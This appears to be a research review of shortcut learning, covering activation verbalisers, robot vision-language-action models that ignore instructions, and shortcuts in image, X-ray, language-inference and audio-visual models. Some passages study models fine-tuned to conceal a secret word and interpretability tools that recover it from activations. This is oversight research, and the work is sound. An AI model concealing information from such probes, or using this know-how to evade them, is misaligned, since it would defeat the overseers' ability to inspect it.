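While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. To find out what information these numbers contain, researchers use activation verbalisation, in which a second language model, the verbaliser, receives a target model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. A verbaliser could give good answers without learning the correspondence between activations and descriptions that researchers care about, because activations also preserve much of the text that the target model has just read. The verbaliser could recover that text and answer from its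 own knowledge.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the input text alone was enough to answer a benchmark's questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They studied two methods, Patchscopes, which needs no extra training, and LIT, which trains the verbaliser on questions about activations. For comparison, they gave a copy of the model with no extra training the input text and the question, but no activations. With Llama (8 billion parameters), this copy averaged 64% of answers right, LIT also 64% and Patchscopes 38%. With Ministral, a model of the same size, the averages were 68%, 61% and 27%.

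This comparison shows that the benchmark does not require access to the target model's internal state. It does not show how the verbalisers got their answers, because they received activations rather than text. Li and colleagues therefore trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. The average score across the six kinds of fact was again 0.64. So the activations contained enough of the text to explain LIT's score, whether or not LIT recovered the text from them.

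The researchers needed facts that only the target model knew, so that they could tell where an answer came from. They invented people and trained the target model on their biographies, then gave it prompts about them and asked the verbaliser about their country, favourite food and four other attributes. In one version, the attributes fitted the stereotypes associated with each name. Another version shuffled the attributes, which made it a conflict test, because the name suggested one answer and the target model had learned another. In a third version, the names and attributes were both made up.

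LIT named the correct country in 72% of cases when the country fitted the name, in 3% when the attributes were shuffled, and in 0% when they were made up. After shuffling, the verbalisers' answers matched the original attributes better than those the target model had learned. The verbalisers were inferring attributes from the names rather than reading them from the target model.

Li and colleagues also reversed the roles, teaching the made-up facts to the verbaliser but not to the target model. A verbaliser that only read the activations should have scored zero, but LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. Some of this could be guessing, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. Guessing would still be a failure, because LIT confidently described knowledge the target model did not have.

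Another possible explanation for the failure on the invented people is that the target model's activations don't contain the relevant fact when it reads a name, in which case no verbaliser could find it. The experiments also used only fairly small models and mostly questions with short answers.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) responded to an earlier version of this work by training verbalisers on about a million examples of more varied tasks. They built their own set of invented people with shuffled attributes. On three openly available models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14%. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%, but the wider training made no clear difference. The openly available target models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions,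 so they may not have stored the facts firmly.

In another test, Karvonen and colleagues used models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The word was not in the prompt, so reconstructing the text would not reveal it. Their verbaliser found the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. But it often gave wrong answers with no indication of uncertainty.

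*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, however, found that publicly released verbalisers of this kind gave vague answers, or confidently wrong ones when pressed for detail. It attributes many apparent successes to "text inversion", where the verbaliser paraphrases the text near an activation, and others to the verbaliser's own knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from training data designed to make text inversion less useful.

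*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) separates reading an activation from answering questions about it. One model turns the activation into text without seeing the question, and another answers from that text alone, so the question's wording can't influence the text. But the first model learns by reconstructing the target model's input, so a correct answer may still reflect only what that input contained.

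A later experiment provides the best evidence so far that a verbaliser can report information beyond what is in the text. It used natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The two models train together, so a description is good if it preserves the information needed to rebuild the activation.

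In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied these verbalisers to twelve models that each concealed a secret word. They had made three versions of each of four base models, one for each of the words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The verbalisers had been trained only on the base models. All three versions of a base model received the same prompts, which contained none of the words. The descriptions named a model's own word at 12% to 25% of prompt positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%.

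Only the activations varied across the three versions, so neither the text nor the verbaliser's own knowledge can explain this difference. The result is narrow, since each model's extra training had centred on a single word, which may have made that word unusually easy to find. It also does not show that the rest of a description is accurate.

A concept can also be present when a verbaliser fails to name it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes verbalisers that failed to name a concept after further training. The original verbaliser could still recover the concept from the same activations, and a linear classifier could still detect it inside the retrained verbalisers. They had the information but did not turn it into the right word, and they usually gave the wrong answer with high confidence.

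## Robots that follow the scene and ignore the instruction

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start from a model already trained on images and text, and add a part that produces the movements. In π0.5, a well-known example, the added part has 300 million parameters and works alongside a language model with 2.6 billion. Developers then train the network to imitate demonstrations, which people often record by steering a robot remotely.

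People collecting robot data tend to repeat one task in a fixed scene, so a model can often infer the instruction from the scene alone. Xing and colleagues asked three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot data, to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead picked up a Coke can, a task that occurs only in a different part of the collection.

### How the instruction drops out of the policy

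Lian and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. Let v be what the camera shows, l the instruction and a the action. The policy π(a|v,l) is the probability of each action given both inputs:

π(a|v,l) = p(l|a,v) p(a|v) / p(l|v).

Here p(a|v) is how often demonstrators took the action in that scene, whatever the instruction was. The term p(l|v) is how often the instruction came with that scene, and p(l|a,v) is how often it came with that action in that scene.

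At the red table in the earlier example, the instruction was always to pick up the cup, so p(l|v) = 1 for that instruction. Knowing what the demonstrator did cannot make it any more certain, so p(l|a,v) = 1 too. This leaves

π(a|v,l) = 1 × p(a|v) / 1 = p(a|v),

which no longer contains the instruction.

Suppose instead that the demonstrators had asked for all four objects equally often at the red table. For the instruction to pick up the cup, p(l|v) would then be ¼, and so would p(a|v) for lifting the cup. The likelihood p(l|a,v) would be 1 for lifting the cup and 0 for lifting anything else. The policy would lift the cup with probability 1 × ¼ / ¼ = 1, so the instruction alone would determine which object it lifted.

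In the most important case, when someone at the red table asks for the spoon, p(l|v) is zero and the right-hand side of the formula is undefined. The demonstrations don't determine what the robot should do there, so the derivation explains why a network can ignore the instruction, but not why it would.

### How far a robot gets without instructions

To measure how well a model could infer its task from the scene, Lian and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on images alone. It succeeded in 44.7% of attempts on 24 simulated household tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions.

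They repeated the test on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks. It has four suites of ten tasks each, according to *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026). In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on three models that had already been trained with instructions. They left the models unchanged and gave them no instructions during the test. With instructions, these models averaged 94% to 97%.

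| LIBERO suite | Lian and colleagues, with instructions | Lian and colleagues, trained without | OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed | π0.5, instruction removed | π0, instruction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 83.2% | 68.2% | 28.0% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 56.6% | 26.8% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 71.6% | 15.6% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.4% |

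In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene, so a robot without instructions can only guess, and most scores are close to one in ten. In the other suites, each scene is used for only one task, so a high score isn't evidence that a robot understands instructions.

Lian and colleagues also trained on BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two collections of real robot recordings. The training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. The first is over 60% higher, so the instructions did help the network fit the data, although Lian and colleagues call the losses comparable. On SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks different from the recordings, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, which they treat as their key evidence for the shortcut. But the ordinary model succeeded in 55.2% of attempts there, so it had not become a vision-only policy.

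### LangForce

The remedy that Lian and colleagues propose, LangForce, is meant to favour actions that reveal something about the instruction. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

log π(a|v,l) − log p(a|v) = log p(l|a,v) − log p(l|v).

Both sides are zero when the policy ignores the instruction. LangForce tries to increase this quantity by running the network with two different input orders. It adds 64 trainable tokens to the input, and the part that produces movements receives only the network's output for these tokens. Each token can draw only on what comes before it, so the 64 tokens can contain only visual information when they are placed between the image and the instruction, but can also contain information from the instruction when they come last.

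The network learns to predict the demonstrated action from both arrangements, with a weight of 0.3 on the vision-only one and 0.7 on the one with both inputs. A further term with a weight of 0.1 rewards it for predicting the instruction better from the image and the tokens than from the image alone. After training, the robot uses only the arrangement with both inputs.

| Test | Ordinary model | LangForce |
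|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 99.4% |
| Real robot, four vegetables | 71 of 120 | 97 of 120 |
| Real robot, block of an unseen colour | 2 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

The 64 tokens alone raised the SimplerEnv score only to 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the training method. But the method may not work for the stated reason. If each scene has only one instruction, log p(l|v) is already zero, its maximum, and the tokens cannot improve on it. Even with several instructions per scene, the tokens in the extra term come before the instruction, so they contain no information about it beyond what is in the image. Predicting instructions may help by keeping the network's language ability in use. After training, the LangForce model could still answer written questions, while the ordinary model produced gibberish.

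Lian and colleagues also report that LangForce predicted the Goal instructions from the image less well than the ordinary model did, with a loss of 9.47 nats per token compared with 8.51 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They conclude that the ordinary model was overconfident. But a model that gave each of the ten instructions equal probability would have a loss of only 2.3 nats for a whole instruction. Both models therefore predicted the instructions very poorly, and the difference between them is not evidence of a shortcut.

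None of the results in the table comes from a conflict test. The real-robot training scenes for the blocks also contained several colours at once, so the scene did not determine the instruction. The gains are real, but they don't show that LangForce can undo a one-to-one match.

### New instructions in familiar scenes

LIBERO's standard test repeats the training tasks with the objects moved very slightly. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with larger changes to the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the background or the task itself, with 50 attempts per task. The new tasks used objects and actions from training.

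Success rates that had been above 90% fell to almost zero when the objects' positions or the task changed. The paper is inconsistent about reworded instructions, describing the models as both severely sensitive to them and apparently stable under them. A robot that understood every word would still fail with moved objects if it always reached for the same spot, so the collapse under new positions is not mainly a failure to follow instructions. π0.5 did somewhat better with moved objects, succeeding in 38% of attempts on the Goal suite, where OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded.

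When Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx", the robot still went for the salad dressing. It grasped at the empty spot when they took the bottle away, and picked up alphabet soup when they put a can of it there. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Restoring linguistic grounding in VLA models via train-free attention recalibration* that π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT often completed the usual task when the instruction contradicted the scene.

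In these cases the robot had no correct alternative, so the usual task might be a reasonable guess. Fang and colleagues provided a correct alternative in LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 tasks with new but feasible instructions in LIBERO scenes. In some tasks the target is an object that was only in the background during training, and in others it is an object that the robot never saw in its LIBERO training. The researchers made 50 attempts per task and recorded how often the robot touched the requested object, how often it completed the task, and how often it did the old training task instead.

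| Model | Parameters | Touched requested object | Touched old target | Completed new task | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 3 billion | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | about 3 billion | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | 37.3% | 56.1% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

The high scores for the old task matter because they show that the robots were competently doing that task even though nobody had asked for it. On its own, a low score for the new task could have meant that the robot lacked the skill or did not know the word.

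Fang and colleagues then removed the old target from the scenes with background objects and kept the instructions the same. On average across the three larger models, the robot touched the requested object in 64.4% of attempts, up from 39.0%, and its success rate rose from 20% to 40%. Having one fewer object to choose from may explain part of this. Still, the robots could often do the new task once the old target was gone.

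### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

Counterfactual action guidance, which Fang and colleagues propose as a remedy, requires no change to the original model. It computes one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀),

where a₀ is the action without the instruction, a₁ is the action with it and ω sets the strength. Suppose that the scene alone would move the arm 10 cm to the left, towards the familiar bowl, and that the instruction reduces this to 4 cm. The instruction's effect is then 6 cm to the right. With ω = 1, the robot behaves as usual. With ω = 1.5 it moves 1 cm to the left, and with ω = 3 it moves 8 cm to the right. If the instruction has no effect at all, a₁ equals a₀ and no value of ω helps.

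The action predicted without the instruction can come from the same model or from a second one trained only on images. For π0.5 with ω = 1.5, the same model raised the success rate on new tasks from 13.2% to 16.8%, and a second model raised it to 21.7%. With the second model, π0.5 did the old task in 36.2% of attempts instead of 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%, even with ω = 3. Setting ω too high made the movements inaccurate.

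Fang and colleagues also tried training π0.5 with the instruction randomly removed from some examples, so that one model could supply both actions. On the tasks with background objects, this model touched the requested object in 9.5% of attempts, compared with 39.3% for ordinary π0.5. Removing the instruction trains the network to act on the scene alone. SCAP, by contrast, masks inputs in an earlier stage of training.

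On a real robot, the researchers recorded 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and at most one of each alternative. After training mostly on the middle of three identical cups, π0.5 took that cup in 8 of 10 attempts when asked for the left cup and in 7 of 10 when asked for the right cup. It did much better with cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta. When asked for either of the two drinks with fewer demonstrations, it reached for the correct can in 19 of 20 attempts. Guidance raised the success rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points across the main real-robot tests.

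A few extra demonstrations helped as well. The table adds up the results for four less practised tasks, with ten attempts at each.

| Demonstrations per less practised task | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

### How separate collections create the match

Xing and colleagues looked for the source of the problem in the way researchers assemble robot data. They studied 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, most of which different groups had recorded in their own laboratories. Pretrained networks turned the first image of each recording into a list of numbers, scaled so that every list had length 1. The diversity of a sub-dataset is then

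1 / average of exp(−t‖x − y‖²),

where x and y are the lists for two randomly chosen recordings and t controls how close two images must be to count as similar. If all the images are identical, the diversity is 1, and it grows as they become less alike. The same formula with x and y from different sub-datasets gives the disparity between them.

Every sub-dataset was much less diverse than common collections of web images. Even DROID, whose creators aimed for variety, was less diverse by several orders of magnitude. The sub-datasets also formed separate clusters with little overlap, and only 165 of about 182,000 task descriptions appeared in more than one. A model can therefore use the background or camera angle to identify which sub-dataset a recording comes from and infer the likely task.

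For two parts that overlap, they extend their formula 4/(D + 4), where D measures the variety within the parts, to an upper limit on the match between viewpoint and instruction:

(4 − C)/(D + 4 − C).

C is the sum of four shares. For each of the two parts, it includes the share of recordings whose instruction also occurs in the other part and the share whose viewpoint does. C ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 4 (complete overlap), and the limit is zero when C is 4.

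This limit does not hold in general, because it ignores how common the shared values are. Suppose there are two viewpoints and two instructions, and each part uses its own viewpoint and its own instruction each 99% of the time, chosen independently. Both parts contain every value, so C is 4 and the formula gives a match of zero, but the actual match on the same scale is about 0.86. A few shared recordings are therefore not enough to make the viewpoint uninformative.

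Their experiments are more convincing than this formula. In LIBERO, they built pairs of sub-datasets, each with its own viewpoints and object positions, then tested the models on swapped combinations. Widening the range of viewpoints within each sub-dataset, or bringing the two ranges closer together, reduced shortcut learning in all three models: π0, the smaller MiniVLA, and Diffusion Policy, which receives no instructions. More varied object positions helped π0 and MiniVLA but not Diffusion Policy.

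More variety can also make the problem worse. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own, each viewpoint identified a single task, and MiniVLA's success on the swapped tests fell to zero.

The researchers tested remedies on a real robot with two cameras. The π0 model had learned to pick up a tissue bag from one viewpoint and a snack bag from the other. Human raters gave each attempt a shortcut score of 1 if the robot clearly followed the viewpoint, 0 if it followed the instruction, and 0.5 if its behaviour was unclear.

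| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with viewpoints swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original two tasks | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object recorded from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| Plus computer-generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

With the third object, the network apparently used the instruction for all three tasks, even though the tissue bag and the snack bag still appeared from one viewpoint each. It needed the instruction to recognise the third task, but it could have fitted all the data with the rule "check for the third object, otherwise go by the viewpoint". In another experiment, the researchers cut objects out of images and pasted them into other scenes, which lowered the real-robot shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25. They have not tested these remedies on anything as large as the full collection.

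### Redundancy, imbalance, phrasing or capacity

One explanation for why robots ignore instructions is that the instructions are redundant. Another is that a model may receive hundreds or thousands of image tokens but only a few dozen word tokens. The training instructions may also use too few phrasings for the model to learn what the words mean, or the model may be too small to learn the task properly.

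The LIBERO results separate redundancy from the other explanations fairly well. The same π0.5 model scored 98.0% on the Goal suite with instructions and 10.2% without them, but kept more than half of its success on the other suites without instructions. Its size and its ratio of image tokens to word tokens were the same throughout, while the suites differed in whether the scene already determined the task. The experiment with the third object also supports redundancy, because new data changed the behaviour of the same kind of model.

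Redundancy does not explain why a robot follows the scene when either input would be enough. Imbalance between the inputs plays a role, as in the two-cue model, where the stronger signal gets most of the weight. Xing and colleagues make a similar argument about Open X-Embodiment, whose sub-datasets differ more in their images than in their instructions. The success of guidance is also consistent with this account, since amplifying the instruction's effect can help only if the instruction already has some effect.

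Without instructions, average scores also varied widely among models trained on the same LIBERO tasks, from 18.5% for π0 to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT. π0's lower score may not mean that it relies less on the scene. It scored only 3.4% on the Goal suite, well below the 10% expected from guessing, so the missing instruction may have disrupted its movements. When given instructions on LIBERO-CF, π0 touched the old target about twice as often as the requested object.

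In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to address both phrasing and imbalance with residual semantic steering. Another model writes many paraphrases of each instruction for the robot to train on. The method also amplifies the difference between the robot's predictions with and without the instruction, much as counterfactual action guidance does.

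| LIBERO test | π0 | π0 with paraphrases | π0.5 | π0.5 with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 94.2% | 94.6% | 95.2% | 98.3% |
| Goal suite, irrelevant words added | 55.8% | 83.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| Goal suite, objects described indirectly | 7.4% | 28.0% | 30.4% | 31.4% |

Narrow phrasing was clearly a problem for π0. The newer π0.5 already handled added words, and paraphrases hardly helped it with indirect descriptions, such as "sealed container typically used for pouring grape-based drinks" for a wine bottle. Paraphrases also leave the match between scene and task intact. A robot can learn that twenty sentences mean "pick up the cup" and still pick up the cup at the red table when given a different instruction. Unfamiliar wording also can't fully explain the failures on LIBERO-CF, where success doubled after the old target was removed, even though the instructions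 stayed the same.

Zhan and colleagues' average scores are hard to interpret because they count success with a blank instruction as an improvement. With steering, π0's success on such trials rose from 25.2% to 63.4%. A robot that does the expected task without any instruction must be relying on the scene. The steering formula cannot have caused the rise, because the difference between the two predictions is zero when the instruction is blank. A change in training is a more likely cause. Success with "Do something" also rose, from 26.3% to 62.5%, although Zhan and colleagues warn that steering may make robots hesitate when an instruction is vague.

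Little evidence suggests that the models ignore instructions because they are too small. The largest model on LIBERO-CF, OpenVLA-OFT, did worst, and the smallest, X-VLA, did about as well as π0.5. These models also differ in design and earlier training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Limited skill is a separate problem, since even with guidance from a second model, π0.5 touched the requested object in 46.3% of attempts but completed the task in only 21.7%.

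### Inside newer models

In October, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied π0.5 and Nvidia's newer GR00T N1.7 in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* Both models had been trained further on LIBERO's Long suite. They changed the instruction, replaced the activations in one layer with those produced by the original wording, and measured how much the replacement changed the error in the predicted movement. A large change means the layer carries information from the instruction that affects the action.

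Reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had some of the largest effects in both models, and removing the instruction also had a strong effect. Naming an object that was not in the scene had a much smaller effect. In GR00T N1.7, it mattered about as little as replacing a noun with a synonym. This may be because the scenes in this suite usually show which objects the task involves, so the network can identify them without their names.

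The results for π0.5 are less certain. Wulff and Cangelosi mostly used a fast approximation, which they checked against the exact method on some layers. The correlation between the two methods was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5. The researchers also compared every predicted movement with the original demonstration, even after reversing the direction in the instruction. A large effect therefore shows that the word changed the movement, but not that the robot would have gone the right way.

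## Evidence from image, language, medical and game-playing models

In most collections of photographs, sentences or X-rays, no cue matches the target in every example. Networks trained on these collections still learn shortcuts, often more than one.

### Photographs with several cues

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-controlled measurements for images. It uses a data set called UrbanCars, in which each picture shows a car against a background, with another object to its right. The network has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the type of car in 95% of the pictures, and so does the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). The two cues vary independently, so both fail to match the car in only 0.25% of the pictures.

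ResNet-50 scored 97.6% on new pictures with the same mix. When both cues did not match the car, it scored 28.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually followed the cues rather than the car.

The researchers then tried group DRO, a training method that gives the most weight to whichever group of pictures has the highest loss. The method needs cue labels to form the groups, and the researchers supplied labels for one cue or for both.

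| Cue labels supplied | Same mix as training | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

Suppressing one shortcut strengthened the other, which is why the paper is named after the fairground game. This probably happens because of how the groups are formed. Grouping the pictures by car and background makes unusual backgrounds count for more, but the object still matches the car 95% of the time within each group. A network that stops relying on the background can therefore rely on the object instead of learning about the car. The gain still outweighed the loss, since accuracy on pictures where both cues were unusual rose by more than ten points.

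ImageNet contains unintended shortcuts. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the carton pictures in its test set do. When Li and colleagues put a similar watermark on every test picture, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. The carton shortcut probably explains only part of the overall fall, because the average probability that the network assigned to "carton" rose by just 7.6 percentage points. The watermark must also have made other things harder to recognise.

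Texture mattered more than background to a ResNet-50 whose last layer the researchers had retrained. The model scored 76.4% on ordinary pictures but only about 7% on pictures restyled as paintings, a change that keeps the outlines but alters the textures. Replacing the background with one from another class lowered its score by about 5 points.

The evidence that remedies backfire is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. Training on repainted pictures improved the score on the repainted test by about 5 points, but the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has 50 test pictures per class, so this 6-point difference is only three pictures.

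In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for such cues in models that answer questions about images. They started from 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. With help from GPT-4o and human reviewers, they picked out errors that seemed to come from a misleading cue, such as an umbrella that leads a model to answer that it is raining on a sunny day. For each error, they generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without. They kept 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

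On the original pictures, all 15 models tested scored between 15% and 38%, below the 41% expected from guessing. These scores make the models look worse than they are, because the researchers chose questions that models had answered wrongly. The scores on the generated pictures are fairer to models that weren't used to select the questions. OpenAI's o3 answered 50% of the questions about generated pictures correctly, compared with 85% of ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. Some of that gap may be due to a difference in difficulty, since the two sets contain different questions.

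### X-rays that reveal the hospital

The classic medical study is Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, which used chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network trained to identify an X-ray's source was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. But the neural network could identify the source without it, since on average nearly three quarters of the regions of an NIH image were each enough to do so with at least 95% confidence.

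The hospital is a useful cue because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. About 91% of the pneumonia images in the two collections therefore came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of the images without pneumonia did. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, while ranking images by hospital alone gave 0.861.

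A network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals together. Within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. On the Indiana images it scored 0.815, compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for the networks trained on one hospital. Combining the data may therefore have helped, but much less than one would expect from the score of 0.931.

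Zech and colleagues tested whether differences in disease rates caused the problem by assembling training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The values in the column for the hospital alone follow from the pneumonia rate at each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
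|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became more informative, the internal score rose and the Indiana score tended to fall. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals for its scores overlap.

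With equal rates, the images presumably revealed the hospital just as clearly, but the network did about as well in Indiana as at home. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a 2026 review, warns more generally that being able to read the hospital from a model's internal representation does not show that the model relies on it. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds strong, easily learned signatures of their source in four widely used X-ray collections, which shows only that the cue is available. For tissue slides, *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) reports that de Jong and colleagues found that all ten large pretrained models they tested strongly represented the medical centre, and that the models' errors also followed it.

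Other diseases can also serve as shortcuts. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to real X-rays that showed none. All the existing models tested raised their predictions for other diseases as well. One of them, ElixrB, raised its predictions for pneumonia or fluid in the lungs by 58 to 75 percentile points, whichever disease the researchers had added.

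Some of these increases may be correct. Radiologists who checked the edited images found that the generator had often enlarged the heart too, in 35–50% of cases for most diseases and 92% for fluid in the lungs. A model that predicted an enlarged heart in those cases was correct. This cannot explain all the increases, since predictions also rose for diseases that the radiologists rarely saw in the edited images.

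### Answering from half of a sentence pair

In natural language inference, a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. If the premise is "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and the hypothesis is "Nobody is making music", the right answer is "contradiction". A model could guess this from the word "nobody" alone, because people who write contradictions for such data sets tend to use negations. In 2018, two research groups showed that classifiers could do well above chance without seeing the premise.

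Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, re-examined the problem using eight large language models. They first confirmed the earlier result on MNLI, a standard inference benchmark. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs in the hypothesis was right 54.3% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

They then deleted all the nouns from both sentences and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept. With chance at 33%, a model that fell from 90% to 70% would keep about 65%. The seven models that answered directly kept 36–70% on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI, a benchmark designed to exclude such cues.

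The models might have memorized MNLI from their training data, which would also help them answer damaged questions. To rule this out, the researchers produced new sentence pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, and volunteers checked the answers. The hypotheses imitated MNLI's style in 168 pairs and avoided its best-known cues in 148.

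| What the models saw | Accuracy kept, MNLI style | Accuracy kept, without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences without nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

The ranges cover all eight models in the first row and seven in the second. Deleting nouns leaves words such as "not" and "never" in place, and every model then did better on the pairs written in MNLI's style than on the others. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes those words, and the reverse was then true for every model tested. The pairs were new, so memorization cannot explain these results.

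The experiment shows what the models do when they have little else to go on. It does not show that they ignore the premise when they can read it. On intact pairs without cues, all eight models scored between 93% and 98%. As with the in-distribution test for stars and moons, a model can therefore score well on MNLI with or without the shortcut. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis similarly conclude that such experiments reveal more about the benchmark than about the model.

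Further training on data in which a cue almost always matches the answer can make a language model much less accurate when the cue is absent. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) trained two language models, each with about a billion parameters, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, using data in which capitalisation indicated the answer. When the cue was right 99% of the time, Llama 3.2 had an accuracy of 49.0% on reviews without it, no better than guessing, compared with 93.2% after training without the cue. Gemma 3's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. These results may not carry over to much larger models.

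### Sounds inferred from the picture

In ordinary videos, a falling plate makes a crash when it hits the floor, so a model that watches the plate can usually describe the sound without listening. In *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) broke this link in videos of everyday accidents, which they chose because the picture strongly suggests a particular sound.

Each altered video keeps its original picture, but its sound is moved earlier or later, replaced with silence, or swapped for the sound of another video. The corresponding questions are whether sound and picture are synchronised, whether there is any sound, and whether the sound fits what is happening. These are conflict tests, since the picture suggests one answer and the soundtrack another. The table gives accuracy on the original videos, then on the altered ones.

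| Model | Parameters | Sound shifted | Sound muted | Sound swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | 54.9% → 46.5% | 100% → 13.4% | 93.6% → 18.3% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 9 billion | 83.8% → 13.7% | 100% → 19.0% | 95.8% → 4.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Omni | 30 billion | 35.9% → 26.8% | 66.2% → 4.2% | 88.7% → 19.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 30 billion | 100% → 1.4% | 95.1% → 0% | 75.4% → 37.3% |
| Ming-Omni 2.0 | 100 billion | 54.2% → 20.1% | 95.7% → 54.9% | 90.1% → 15.5% |
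| MiMo-V2.5 | 311 billion | 73.9% → 9.9% | 99.3% → 2.1% | 89.4% → 15.3% |

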